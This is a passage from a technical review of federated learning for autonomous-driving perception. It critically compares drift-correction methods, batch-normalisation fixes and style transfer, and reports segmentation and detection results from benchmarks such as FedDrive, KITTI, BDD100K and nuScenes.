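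Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether this happens in federated training, using 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 or one of two easier datasets, divided among eight clients. On CIFAR-10 the sharpness rose and levelled off under both FedAvg and SCAFFOLD. Doubling the learning rate halved the level, while changing the number of local steps had almost no effect on it. In one SCAFFOLD run with a learning rate of 0.005, the sharpness settled at about 1,250. The theory calls for a sharpness on the order of $1/(\eta K)$, which is about 6 with their usual 32 local steps, so the run was about 200 times too high. They also found that the deviation of each method's update from the true global gradient rose strongly with sharpness under SCAFFOLD but hardly at all under FedAvg. The networks were small and the task was classification, so the study doesn't show how strong this mechanism is in a detector.

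Their account fits the earlier replications they review. In a 2024 comparison by Baumgart and colleagues, SCAFFOLD failed in many cases, especially with strongly non-IID data, and failed catastrophically without gradient clipping, which caps the size of each step. Two other groups did better by correcting only the network's final layer. In one of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with 16 clients, however, SCAFFOLD reached 74.7% against 64.2% for FedAvg, although FedNova came close (73.2%) without control variates. SCAFFOLD may therefore help a perception model, but it may also make training unstable, and the theorem does not establish which will happen.

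### What a bound on the average loss leaves out

Even if all the assumptions held and SCAFFOLD or FedDyn reached the optimum exactly, the result would be the model that pooled training would have given, which can still perform poorly for some clients. In the example, correcting the drift moves the model from 6.04 to 8, which cuts client 2's loss from 31.3 to 8 but raises client 1's from 18.2 to 32. If client 1 were the car that drives at night, the correction would have made the model worse for that car. The highest client loss also rises slightly, from 31.3 to 32. Minimizing the highest client loss would instead give a model at 6.67, where both losses are 22.2.

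The bound limits the average loss but not how the loss is distributed across classes, so a model can satisfy it and still perform poorly on rare ones. If pedestrians at night make up 1% of the training examples, a model can be within 0.01 of the best average loss while its loss on those pedestrians is 1.0 higher than the best model's. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, an increase of 1.0 would lower that probability from 80% to 29%, for example. The guarantee is weaker still in the non-convex case, because two models with zero gradient can have different recall for the same class.

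The bounds also concern training loss, so they do not cover calibration on new images. A network can fit its training data closely and still be overconfident on other images. The objective excludes unseen domains, such as a city where no client has driven.

Even for conditions that some client has recorded, the theorems assume that the server samples clients without regard to their data. Cars that are often offline break this assumption. In *VARS-FL*, a study of intrusion detection on networked devices, Lakas and Ferrag (2026) point out that servers often under-select clients with rare but important classes, and that FedProx and SCAFFOLD do not change how clients are selected.

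Fantauzzo and colleagues observe that work on client drift has concentrated on label skew, whereas differences in city, weather and camera mostly produce feature skew. In networks with batch normalisation, feature skew also distorts the stored image statistics, and gradient corrections do not fix this.

### What the corrections cost in vehicles

FedProx, FedNova and server momentum add little overhead on the car, and none of them requires it to store anything between rounds. FedProx keeps the global model in memory during local training, FedNova rescales the update before averaging, and server momentum stores one extra model-sized vector on the server.

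SCAFFOLD and FedDyn require each car to store a vector as large as the model between rounds, and SCAFFOLD also transmits one in each direction. For an illustrative detector with 50 million weights of four bytes each, a car under FedAvg downloads 200 MB and uploads 200 MB per round. Under SCAFFOLD, it downloads and uploads 400 MB each, and stores 200 MB until it next participates. FedDyn needs the same storage but no extra traffic, because each car computes its stored gradient from the change in its own weights during local training.

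The extra data a method sends each round can cancel out its saving in rounds. Acar and colleagues measured the total data sent to reach 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clients holding 50 images each, classes spread unevenly across clients, and 10% of clients taking part in each round. Taking the data FedAvg sends in one round as one unit, FedDyn needed 350 units, FedProx 1,517, FedAvg 1,962 and SCAFFOLD 2,138. SCAFFOLD sent more data than FedAvg even though it needed only about half as many rounds.

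The gradient that SCAFFOLD stores on each car takes up little space compared with the data the car records. The harder problem is that a car can use its stored gradient only if it is selected again. Suppose a fleet of 100,000 cars trains for 1,000 rounds with 100 randomly chosen cars in each. About 37% of the cars never take part, 37% take part once, and only 26% return and can use what they stored. Those cars return after hundreds of rounds on average, by which time the model has changed and the stored gradient is out of date. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020) states without qualification, for phones and similar devices, that SCAFFOLD does not work where clients cannot keep state between rounds.

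The corrections in SCAFFOLD and FedDyn are mostly inactive the first time a car participates. SCAFFOLD's $c_i$ is zero, so the car has no bias estimate to subtract and drifts much as it would under FedAvg. FedDyn's stored gradient is also zero, which reduces its local problem to that of FedProx. If most cars in a fleet participate only once, their local training will be roughly that of the simpler methods, despite the added complexity. Published tests of client sampling hardly cover this case. In the most extreme setting tested by Karimireddy and colleagues, one client out of 100 trained per round and SCAFFOLD needed 790 rounds, so each client still trained about eight times on average.

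One way around this is to keep the memory on the server. *FedStale* (2024) uses absent clients' earlier updates to correct for their absence, so clients send no more than under FedAvg. But storing one past update for each of 100,000 cars takes 20 terabytes with the 200 MB model, and the server still has nothing for a car that has never reported. A related method, MIFA, requires every client to take part in the first round, which *FedAdaVR* (2026) notes is rarely possible in practice. It is not feasible for a fleet spread over garages and mobile networks.

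A federation of a few national data centres has none of these difficulties. Every client can join every round, so $N/S$ is 1 and the stored corrections are only one round old. An extra few hundred megabytes per exchange is trivial. The smoothness assumption remains doubtful, because the clients still train deep networks and, with large datasets and rare synchronisation, may take thousands of local steps between averages.

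## Segmentation experiments with cities, weather and viewpoints divided among clients

The main evidence on how much client drift degrades semantic segmentation in driving models comes from FedDrive, a benchmark that Fantauzzo and colleagues built in 2022. They trained the same network with clients that each held a random mixture of images, and again with clients that each held images from a single city or driving condition. They then tested it in conditions the clients had recorded and in conditions none of them had. *FedDrive v2* (Fanì, Ciccone and Caputo, 2023) added a new camera viewpoint and a split by object class.

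### How the benchmark divides the data

The first dataset, Cityscapes, contains real street photographs taken in good weather in 50 cities, with 2,975 images for training, 500 for testing and 19 classes. Eight clients split the images from each of the 18 training cities, making 144 clients with 10 to 45 images each. In the mixed version, 146 clients hold images drawn at random from all the training cities. The test images always come from cities that no client has.

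The second dataset, IDDA, is synthetic. It combines seven towns, five camera positions that imitate different vehicles, and three weather or lighting conditions (noon, sunset and rain) into 105 domains, with labels for 16 classes. In the split version, each client holds 48 images from one domain, and in the mixed version, each holds 48 images drawn at random from the training domains. Each setting withholds one condition from every client: a rural town, all rain, or (in the 2023 extension) every image taken from the height of a bus. The "seen" test set contains new images from the training domains, and the "unseen" test set contains only images of the withheld condition.

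In each round, five clients train BiSeNet V2, a small network suited to limited hardware, for two passes over their own images. After 1,600 rounds, each client has taken part between 55 and 116 times on average, depending on the setting. A car in a large fleet might take part only once, so the benchmark is easier than a real fleet in this respect. Because the scores fluctuated, Fantauzzo and colleagues averaged the evaluations from the last 100 rounds. Their error margins measure fluctuation late in training, not variation between repeated runs. Fantauzzo and colleagues also give no pooled baseline, so the mixed clients have to serve as the reference.

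### Damage from the split and damage from missing conditions

The mIoU scores of plain FedAvg on IDDA are:

| Withheld condition | Seen, mixed clients | Seen, split clients | Unseen, mixed clients | Unseen, split clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country town | 63.57 | 42.43 | 49.74 | 40.01 |
| Rain | 62.72 | 38.18 | 27.61 | 26.75 |
| Bus viewpoint | 64.87 | 45.71 | 58.51 | 38.13 |

FedAvg loses 19 to 25 points on seen domains when each client holds a single domain. The clients together still have images from all of these domains, so a better training procedure could in principle recover this loss.

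In unseen rain the split hardly matters. Even with mixed clients the score falls from 62.72 in familiar weather to 27.61, and splitting the clients lowers it by less than one further point, well within the fluctuation. Nearly all the harm comes from the lack of rain in the training data. The bus viewpoint shows the opposite pattern. Mixed clients lose only 6 points on it, probably because four other camera positions have taught the network enough, and the split then costs another 20. For the country town, the missing scenery costs 14 points and the split another 10. (The FedDrive paper's text puts the split's cost in unseen conditions at about 2 points for the country town and 12 for rain. Those figures match the gaps between the split model's seen and unseen scores, and the table gives 9.7 and 0.9.)

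A small gap between seen and unseen scores is therefore a poor sign of robustness. The split model scores 42.43 on seen domains and 40.01 in the country town, and the gap is small only because the model is weak on both.

On Cityscapes, the split lowers the score by about 2 points, from 45.62 to 43.33. All the dataset's photographs show Central European streets in good weather, so its cities look much alike. *FedS2R* (Lian, Gómez and López, 2025) criticises FedDrive for measuring generalisation across cities of a single dataset. The criticism is fair for Cityscapes but weaker for the IDDA settings, which withhold a whole type of weather or landscape.

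### Why averaged batch normalisation fails

Much of the damage from the split goes back to one kind of layer. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network so that the next layer always receives inputs in a familiar range. For each channel, meaning the output of one learned filter, it computes

$$\text{BN}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift. During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch of images and keeps running averages of them for use after training. Plain FedAvg averages $\mu$, $\sigma^2$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ across clients.

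Suppose a channel responds to brightness. In this invented example, its values have mean 10 and variance 4 at a client that drives by day, and mean 2 and variance 1 at a client that drives at night. In local training each client subtracts its own mean, so both see values centred on zero. The server then averages the statistics to a mean of 6 and a variance of 2.5, which turn a typical daytime value into +2.5 and a typical night value into −2.5. Many networks next set all negative values to zero. With $\gamma=1$, $\beta=0$ and normally distributed values, about half the values pass this step during local training at either client. After averaging, 98% pass by day and almost none at night, so the network has in effect lost the channel for night images.

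The averaged variance of 2.5 is also too small, because FedAvg leaves out the 16 that comes from the distance between the two clients' means. The variance of the pooled data would be 2.5 + 16 = 18.5. With pooled statistics, the typical night value would be −0.9, which is off-centre but usable.

Wang, Shi and Chang (2023), in *Why Batch Normalization Damage Federated Learning on Non-IID Data?*, show that the mismatch between local and global statistics also makes the clients' gradients deviate from those of the global model during training, which slows and biases convergence.

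### FedBN and SiloBN

The simplest remedy is to keep all four batch normalisation quantities on each client and average only the rest of the network, as *FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does. In the paper's illustration, two clients fit the one-weight model $\cos(wx)$ to inputs that differ only in spread. The averaged weight gave a large error with averaged normalisation but did very well with a client's own normalisation.

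They also prove that FedBN's guaranteed rate of reducing training error is at least as fast as FedAvg's in a simplified case, a very wide two-layer network that takes one local step per round. The rate depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records how similarly the network responds to each pair of training examples. FedBN sets the entries for pairs from different clients to zero, which cannot lower that eigenvalue. The proof covers only the clients' own training data.

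In an image-classification test with four picture sources, one per client, the client with DSLR photographs had 78.7% accuracy when it trained alone. Its accuracy fell to 66.9% with FedAvg and 65.0% with FedProx, whose penalty against drift did not help, but reached 83.1% with FedBN, which keeps normalisation local.

However, FedBN gives each client its own model, so a car in a domain where no client has trained has no normalisation values to use. Fantauzzo and colleagues could therefore score FedBN only on domains seen in training, where it reached 54.39 in the country setting and 56.45 in the rain setting, compared with 42.43 and 38.18 for FedAvg.

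SiloBN avoids this problem by sharing only two of the four quantities. Andreux, Ogier du Terrail and colleagues (2020), in *Siloed Federated Learning for Multi-Centric Histopathology Datasets*, designed it for hospitals whose tissue slides differ in staining and scanning. The mean and variance describe the local images, so they stay on the client. The learned scale and shift can transfer between domains, so the server averages them with the other weights. For a new domain, SiloBN uses AdaBN, in which the operator passes a batch of new images through the frozen network, records each channel's mean and variance, and uses those from then on. This needs no labels or training.

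A tumour classifier with batch normalisation, trained on slides from two hospitals with ten local steps per round, scored 0.73 under FedAvg and 0.94 under SiloBN on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect. Pooled training also scored 0.94. Removing the batch normalisation layers raised FedAvg's score to 0.92, which supports the view that averaging those layers had caused its low score.

### Sharing image styles with CFSI and LAB

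In the other approach, clients share a little information about what their images look like, and each client recolours some of its own training images to resemble other clients' images.

CFSI (continuous frequency space interpolation) comes from FedDG, a method for medical images that, as *Federated Learning for Cross-Modality Medical Image Segmentation via Augmentation-Driven Generalization* (2026) describes it, lets clients vary their training data without exchanging raw images. A Fourier transform separates an image into an amplitude spectrum, which mostly carries colour and brightness, and a phase spectrum, which carries the shapes. Clients put their amplitude spectra in a shared bank. To restyle an image, a client draws a foreign amplitude $A_T$ from the bank, mixes it with the image's own amplitude $A_S$,

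$$\hat A = (1-\lambda)A_S + \lambda A_T ,$$

with $\lambda$ chosen at random between 0 and 1, and converts the result back using the original phase. FedDG mixes each image with every other domain. Fantauzzo and colleagues found this too expensive for many domains, so they restyled half of each client's images with one foreign spectrum each. When $\lambda$ is high the images show artefacts, and when it is low they barely change.

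LAB is simpler. It converts the image to a colour space with one channel for lightness and two for colour, and gives each channel the mean and standard deviation of a foreign image:

$$\hat x = \frac{x-\mu_S}{\sigma_S}\,\sigma_T + \mu_T .$$

If a night image has mean lightness 20 and standard deviation 10, and the target has mean 60 and standard deviation 20, a pixel's lightness changes from 30 to 80. A client shares only six numbers per image, whereas CFSI requires it to share a whole spectrum.

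The scores in unseen conditions, all with split clients except in the first row, are:

| Method | Cityscapes, new cities | IDDA, country town | IDDA, rain | IDDA, bus viewpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg, mixed clients | 45.62 | 49.74 | 27.61 | 58.51 |
| FedAvg | 43.33 | 40.01 | 26.75 | 38.13 |
| FedAvg + CFSI | 40.55 | 45.70 | 31.05 | 48.88 |
| FedAvg + LAB | 42.69 | 45.68 | 26.82 | 50.48 |
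| SiloBN | 52.86 | 45.32 | 50.03 | 47.37 |
| SiloBN + CFSI | 52.11 | 49.17 | 50.54 | 55.84 |
| SiloBN + LAB | 53.37 | 50.43 | 53.99 | 56.23 |

Style transfer recovers much of the performance lost by splitting the data among clients. LAB raises FedAvg's score from 38.18 to 58.85 on the seen domains of the rain setting. It does not help in unseen rain, where FedAvg stays at about 26.8, because the shared bank contains only the styles of dry images. On Cityscapes, neither technique helps FedAvg, since the cities already look alike.

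SiloBN nearly doubles the score in rain. In the country town it raises the score only from 40.01 to 45.32, which is still below FedAvg with mixed clients. The rural images have much the same light and colours as the training images, but their layout is different and they rarely show a pavement beside the road. Resetting a channel's mean and variance can correct for a darker or greyer picture, but it cannot teach the network where a road without a kerb ends.

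Fantauzzo and colleagues conclude that SiloBN works only when the shift is in appearance. Its 9.5-point gain on Cityscapes doesn't fit that conclusion well, because they describe the differences between those cities as mainly semantic. It even beats FedAvg with mixed clients there. One possible reason is that clients with 10 to 45 images produce noisy statistics, so averaging them does harm even without domain shift, but the benchmark has no test that could confirm this.

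All these scores are averages over classes, so a rise from 27 to 54 in rain doesn't show how many pedestrians the network still misses there.

### Label skew does less harm

Fanì and colleagues wanted to know whether dividing classes unevenly among clients hurts segmentation as much as dividing conditions unevenly. Their algorithm finds the class that appears in the fewest remaining images, gives images containing it to one client until that client is full, and repeats this for the next client. The first clients therefore get most of the images with the rarest classes.

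With this split, FedAvg scored 58.09, 58.75 and 60.47 on the seen domains of the country, rain and bus settings, 4 to 5.5 points lower than with mixed clients. Splitting by domain lowered scores by 19 to 25 points. On Cityscapes, this split lowered the score by about 1 point. In the classification experiments behind much of the client-drift literature, each image contains one labelled object, so a client can easily hold only two or three classes. A street image almost always contains road, buildings, sky and cars, so every client has most of the classes even after a determined effort to separate them.

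This result supports Fantauzzo and colleagues' decision to focus on feature skew, but only for average scores. Scores for classes that occupy few pixels, such as riders, could fall much more than the average.

### What recomputed statistics depend on

Under the label-skew split, where clients differ by class, each client can hold images from many domains, so the clients' normalisation statistics should disagree much less than under the domain split. SiloBN still raised the score in unseen rain from 29.46 to 54.68, a gain of 25 points, compared with 23 under the domain split. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from recomputing the statistics on rainy images at test time, and little from fixing how they are averaged across clients.

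That makes the comparison with FedAvg uneven. FedAvg used statistics from dry weather when tested in rain, while SiloBN had already processed unlabelled rainy images. Neither FedDrive paper gives a score for FedAvg with recomputed statistics, which would separate the effect of SiloBN from that of recomputing the statistics. The rain result still suggests that unlabelled images from the missing condition can close part of a coverage gap, though those images must first be collected.

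Results also depend on which images the statistics come from. For the seen domains, Fanì and colleagues compared statistics computed on the whole mixed test set with those stored by each domain's own client. In the rain setting, SiloBN scored 54.36 with the mixed statistics and 62.48 with the domain's own. With server momentum added, the difference grew to 12 points. With LAB it almost disappeared (65.90 and 65.85), presumably because training on restyled images had made the network less sensitive to which statistics were used.

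When rain starts, a car could compute new statistics only from the frames it has recorded since then, and consecutive frames show almost the same scene. A tunnel or a lorry filling the view would shift the averages for reasons unrelated to the weather. Until the statistics settled, the car would have to use either values for dry roads or values from too few images. The IDDA test avoids these problems because it has a large, varied set of rainy images. Recomputation also changes the network after its makers have tested it, so a safety case would have to cover the procedure as well as the weights.

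### Server momentum in the same tables

Server momentum, which smooths the server's updates over several rounds, helps most when the clients are alike. On IDDA's seen domains it added 7 to 8 points with mixed clients, reaching 71.27 in the country setting, and 2 to 3 points with split clients. In unseen rain it raised FedAvg with split clients from 26.75 to 31.91, but that score fluctuated by nearly 4 points. With SiloBN, momentum barely changed the unseen scores, and the rain score fell from 50.03 to 48.49.

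Fanì and colleagues found that momentum lowered the score on Cityscapes from 43.33 to 37.83 for clients split by city, and by a similar amount for mixed clients. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, was the best server optimiser on Cityscapes but did poorly in most IDDA experiments. A developer could not assume that a server optimiser chosen on one dataset would suit the other.

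### Transformers and pretrained models

FedDrive's network is small by current standards, and more recent segmentation models usually have a transformer as their encoder. Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance from each input alone and stores nothing between images. The clients then have no running statistics to average badly or, under SiloBN, to keep local. Methods for networks that still use batch normalisation continue to build on SiloBN's idea. *When Cars meet Drones* (Rizzoli, Caligiuri and colleagues, 2024) presents HyperFLAW, which is designed for cars and drones with unlabelled images in bad weather and adapts its batch normalisation to the weather.

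Splitting data among clients still does damage when batch normalisation is removed. Lian and colleagues used Mask2Former, a transformer-based segmentation model, with a large encoder pretrained on ImageNet. Three clients each trained on a different synthetic dataset, a server held a fourth, and the clients sent their weights only once. The test sets were five real datasets that no participant had used, including ACDC, which covers fog, night, rain and snow.

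Averaged over those test sets, a model pooled from all four synthetic datasets scored 60.7, while FedAvg scored between 37.2 and 55.7, depending on which dataset the server held. In its worst configuration, FedAvg had an IoU of 0.0 on Cityscapes for truck, train and terrain, classes on which the pooled model scored between 40 and 58. FedAvg also did badly after one round in *FedE2E* (2026), a study of end-to-end driving models. A single round with long local training is an extreme case of client drift, so these figures are weak evidence of how a federation that averages every few hundred steps would perform.

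Lian and colleagues replaced averaging with distillation. The three client models label the server's images, and a new model learns to reproduce their combined outputs. The server also generates synthetic images of classes on which the client models disagree. The method scored 56.0 to 58.5, close to the pooled baseline, but it has two weaknesses that are not visible in the average score.

The first concerns vulnerable road users. When the server held the UrbanSyn dataset, distillation raised the average over all test sets from 53.9 to 58.4. On Cityscapes, however, the IoU fell from 57.8 to 37.9 for riders and from 72.4 to 60.7 for bicycles. FedAvg had an advantage here because it trained on UrbanSyn's labels, which distillation does not use. A developer who looked only at the overall mean would choose the model that is much worse at segmenting cyclists on Cityscapes.

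Splitting the data among clients also reduced accuracy in bad weather. When the three clients held real datasets (Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary), distillation came within 3 points of the pooled model on Indian roads. On ACDC it scored 57.6 to 59.9, against 70.7 for pooled training. The pooled model learned to handle fog, night, rain and snow from the clients' own images, so the 11 to 13 point gap comes from splitting the data rather than from a lack of bad-weather images. The server's synthetic images may have included too little bad weather for the client models to pass on what they had learned.

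A milder split lowers performance less. *FRIEREN* (Shen, 2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained as part of CLIP, a model trained on image and text pairs from the web. Training began centrally on Cityscapes and continued across 28 clients with labelled ACDC images, each holding two to four kinds of bad weather. The federated model scored 75.43 on ACDC and a model trained on the pooled data scored 77.89, a gap of 2.5 points. These clients differ from one another far less than FedDrive's single-domain clients do, and they start with a good model of city streets.

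The gap was far larger on Cityscapes divided among 144 clients by city, where federated training scored 55.99 after pretraining on synthetic images and central training scored 81.86. Shen also gives 81.86 for a separate model trained on Cityscapes with different starting weights and a longer schedule, so the gap probably reflects more than the effect of federation. On the same client split, Shen quotes 59.40 for federated training and 66.64 for central training with LADD, a method from *Learning Across Domains and Devices* (2022) that groups clients by image style. Both gaps exceed the 2 points that FedDrive measured between mixed and split clients. They cover the whole loss from federated training compared with pooled training, including the effect of spreading the data across many small clients, which already affects FedDrive's mixed reference.

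Methods for reducing client drift do not look more promising in this setting. Shen tested one that combines momentum with control variates, the gradient corrections also used in SCAFFOLD. It scored 27.66, compared with 36.91 for FedAvg, though the test started from a much weaker model than the main experiments did. Shen also cites earlier work on segmentation in which FedProx and FedDyn did no better than FedAvg on non-IID data.

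Missing conditions still reduce the accuracy of pretrained models, though a stronger model can make up much of the difference. Shen's network scored 81.86 in clear weather and 61.85 on ACDC before it had trained on any bad weather. Self-training on unlabelled ACDC images raised the ACDC score to 66.08 when the images were pooled and to 64.43 when they were divided among the clients. VLTSeg, a larger model of the same general kind that worked at higher resolution, reached 77.91 on ACDC without training on it, matching Shen's network when it was trained with every ACDC label. Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025), in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, likewise find that pretrained foundation models now strongly influence how well centrally trained segmentation generalises. The benefit comes from pretraining images collected outside the fleet, which may well include the rain and darkness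 that the clients lack.

Lian et al. and Shen each compare federated with pooled training, but neither includes a control like FedDrive's, in which the same data is divided so that each client holds a mix. The transformer experiments show that splitting the data among clients can still lower scores by many points and that unfamiliar weather remains hard, but they do not measure how much of the drop comes from differences between the clients.

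## Object detection experiments under uneven data, darkness and bad weather

When Fantauzzo and colleagues gave each client a single domain, FedAvg lost 19 to 25 points on segmentation. In object detection, published drops range from nothing to more than half of the pooled model's score. Much of this variation comes from how the experimenters divided the images and how long they trained the pooled model.

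In September 2025, Cherukuri and colleagues published tests of four detectors on three public driving datasets. Three of the detectors, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv11, are fast convolutional networks that locate and classify objects in one pass. The fourth, Deformable DETR, is slower and transformer-based. KITTI contains 7,481 labelled urban images with little variety in weather or light. BDD100K covers American roads and has labels for weather and time of day, and nuScenes covers Boston and Singapore. They split BDD100K among eight simulated clients and each of the other two datasets among four. Federated training ran for ten rounds with the YOLO models and thirty with Deformable DETR, and each client made three passes over its local data per round.

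The mAP scores of the three YOLO models at 50% overlap were:

| Dataset | Detector | Pooled | FedAvg | FedProx | Asynchronous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI | YOLOv5 | 78.4 | 82.9 | 83.4 | 78.3 |
| KITTI | YOLOv8 | 81.6 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 82.0 |
| KITTI | YOLOv11 | 77.6 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 80.1 |
| BDD100K | YOLOv5 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 42.3 |
| BDD100K | YOLOv8 | 61.4 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 45.7 |
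| BDD100K | YOLOv11 | 60.2 | 60.5 | 60.7 | 44.1 |
| nuScenes | YOLOv5 | 53.2 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 38.6 |
| nuScenes | YOLOv8 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 41.8 |
| nuScenes | YOLOv11 | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.9 | 41.7 |

At face value, federated training beats pooled training and FedProx beats FedAvg. The set-up undermines both conclusions.

### FedProx had little to correct

FedProx, which penalises local models for moving away from the global one, scored at most 0.5 points higher than FedAvg in these nine comparisons, and 0.3 higher on average. It also made training at the largest client take 15% to 18% longer. In further runs with other image and batch sizes, its lead reached 0.7 points twice. One of those leads is based on a FedAvg score that appears as 58.9 in one table and 59.3 in another.

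Cherukuri and colleagues say they had no time to repeat their runs. *RESFL* (2025), a study of privacy and fairness in federated detection, ran FedAvg with three random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7 mAP points, which gives a sense of the noise. FedProx never scored below FedAvg in Cherukuri and colleagues' tests, so it may have a small real advantage. But the runs share the same client splits, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

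The likelier reason for the near-tie is the data. Cherukuri and colleagues describe their splits of KITTI and BDD100K as uneven in object classes, with some clients holding higher proportions of the frequent ones. Their own counts of labelled objects give a different picture. For BDD100K, the percentages work out as follows:

| Client | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
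| Share of all objects | 50.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cars, within client | 55.3 | 55.7 | 55.2 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 55.4 |
| Pedestrians, within client | 7.2 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Riders, within client | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The largest client has 66 times as many objects as the smallest, but nearly the same mix of object classes. The share of riders varies more, though clients 6 to 8 have only 20 to 48 riders each. In KITTI, cars make up 71% to 73% of the objects at every client, and pedestrians about 11%. The nuScenes split gives the four clients 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the data.

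This is mostly quantity skew. Each client holds a larger or smaller sample of about the same distribution, so the clients' optima nearly coincide and their local models have little reason to drift apart. In image classification, *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) likewise found that quantity skew left final performance unchanged under every aggregation method tested. The near-tie therefore doesn't show how FedProx would do in a fleet whose cars see different things. (*BlocksecRT-DETR* (2026) divides KITTI more harshly, removing one whole class from each of five clients.)

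### Comparing fairly with a pooled baseline

On KITTI, FedAvg scored 4.5 to 6.4 points above the pooled model. But Cherukuri and colleagues trained the pooled model for ten passes over the data, while each federated client made thirty passes over its own. On BDD100K, FedAvg led by 0.1 to 0.4 points. Stopping the pooled model's training too early on KITTI could explain the difference, because BDD100K has roughly nine times as many images, so ten passes over it involve far more gradient steps.

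The Deformable DETR comparison has the same problem. The model scored 74.67 with FedAvg and 68.07 with pooled training on KITTI, and 58.04 and 53.56 respectively on BDD100K, but the federated version had 90 local passes and the pooled version had 50. Averaging several models can steady training, so part of the federated lead may be real, but this design can't separate the effect of averaging from that of the extra training.

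In *FedPylot*, Quéméneur and Cherkaoui (2024) trained federated and centralized versions of YOLOv7 for 150 epochs each, starting from weights pretrained on everyday photographs. They split the KITTI training images randomly among five clients. They divided nuImages, a dataset of 2D boxes from the makers of nuScenes, among ten clients by city, month and driving log. Three clients held images from Boston and seven held images from Singapore. Five of the Singapore clients covered the same summer months but held different drives.

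Pooled training scored higher in every comparison, but the size of the gap depended on the local training recipe. With a fixed learning rate, FedAvg reached at most 59.5 on KITTI, compared with 73.7 for the pooled model. The federated score rose to 68.3 when each client used the detector's usual warm-up, decaying learning rate and momentum. About nine points of the gap between a fully tuned pooled model and plain FedAvg therefore came from the recipe rather than from federation.

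Even the better recipe left a gap of 5.4 points on KITTI, where the clients' images came from the same distribution. On nuImages, where the clients differed by place and time, the gap was about the same, at 5.1 points with ten classes and 4.9 with all 23. As a share of the pooled score, the gap was 7% on KITTI, 10% on nuImages with ten classes and 15% with all 23. Federated training can therefore lower scores by several points even when the clients' data are IID, and these experiments do not isolate how much the non-IID split added. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui also report scores from the round that did best on the test images, which inflates every score somewhat.

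Splitting BDD100K by weather reduced detection accuracy less. *Navigating Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2023) gave cloudy, overcast, rainy and snowy images to four separate participants and trained YOLOv5 with all labels available. The average mAP was 60.8, compared with 61.3 when every participant held a balanced mixture and 60.5 for pooled training. However, the study evaluated each participant's own model on that participant's data, so these results don't measure the performance of one shared model.

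At the other extreme, *FedCKA* (Verhoog, Ünal and Caesar, 2026) tested 3D object detection from cameras and lidar. It divided nuScenes among five clients: Boston on clear days, Boston on rainy days, Singapore by day, Singapore on clear nights and Singapore on rainy nights. FedAvg's mAP was 0.30, compared with an average of 0.52 for clients that trained alone and 0.65 for the pooled model.

| Experiment | How the clients differ | Pooled | Federated |
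| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Navigating Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning*, BDD100K | Weather | 60.5 | 60.8 |
| Quéméneur and Cherkaoui, KITTI | Random split | 73.7 | 68.3 |
| Quéméneur and Cherkaoui, nuImages, 10 classes | City, month, drive | 52.9 | 47.8 |
| Quéméneur and Cherkaoui, nuImages, 23 classes | City, month, drive | 33.2 | 28.3 |
| Verhoog and colleagues, nuScenes in 3D | City, light, weather | 65 | 30 |

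(The studies use different versions of mAP, so only scores within a row are comparable.)

Verhoog and colleagues' pooled model is a single set of weights, like FedAvg's, and it beat the clients' own models in all five domains. The domains therefore do not require conflicting detectors, and something in the federated procedure caused FedAvg's failure, which they take as a sign of how far apart the domains are. FedDyn, which corrects client drift, raised the mAP from 0.30 to 0.38, a much larger gain than FedProx achieved under quantity skew. Drift is thus probably part of the cause, although neither score comes from repeated runs. Unequal training may again account for some of the gap, since the paper specifies 40 rounds of one local pass for the federated methods but gives no number of passes for the pooled model.

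### Quantity, label and feature skew one at a time

In *Federated object detection for defence and security applications* (2025), van der Spek, van Rooijen and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, created the three kinds of skew separately. They trained detectors on playing cards, aerial photographs of people and vehicles (the VisDrone dataset), and videos of small drones. All the experiments used FedBN, in which each client keeps its own batch normalisation.

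For four clients sharing VisDrone, the mean mAP at 50% overlap was:

| Kind of skew | No skew: alone | No skew: federated | Strongest skew: alone | Strongest skew: federated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Label | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Feature | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Quantity skew looks by far the worst because the mean counts all four clients equally, however few images they hold. This explains the apparent contradiction with the results on BDD100K. In the strongest case, the four clients held 4,184, 2,287, 3 and 1 images. The two large clients did as well as they had without skew, while clients with fewer than 40 images ended up with useless models. Van der Spek and colleagues suspect that so few images cannot provide reliable normalisation statistics.

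Their card experiment supports that explanation. The detector's normalisation layers are frozen, so FedBN has nothing to leave out of the averaging and behaves like FedAvg. With 62 images at one client and one at the other, the federated model scored 0.67 at both, while the client with one image scored 0.00 when it trained alone. Having little data therefore did not harm a client that received the whole shared model. Running FedAvg on VisDrone would have settled the question, but Van der Spek and colleagues did not do this.

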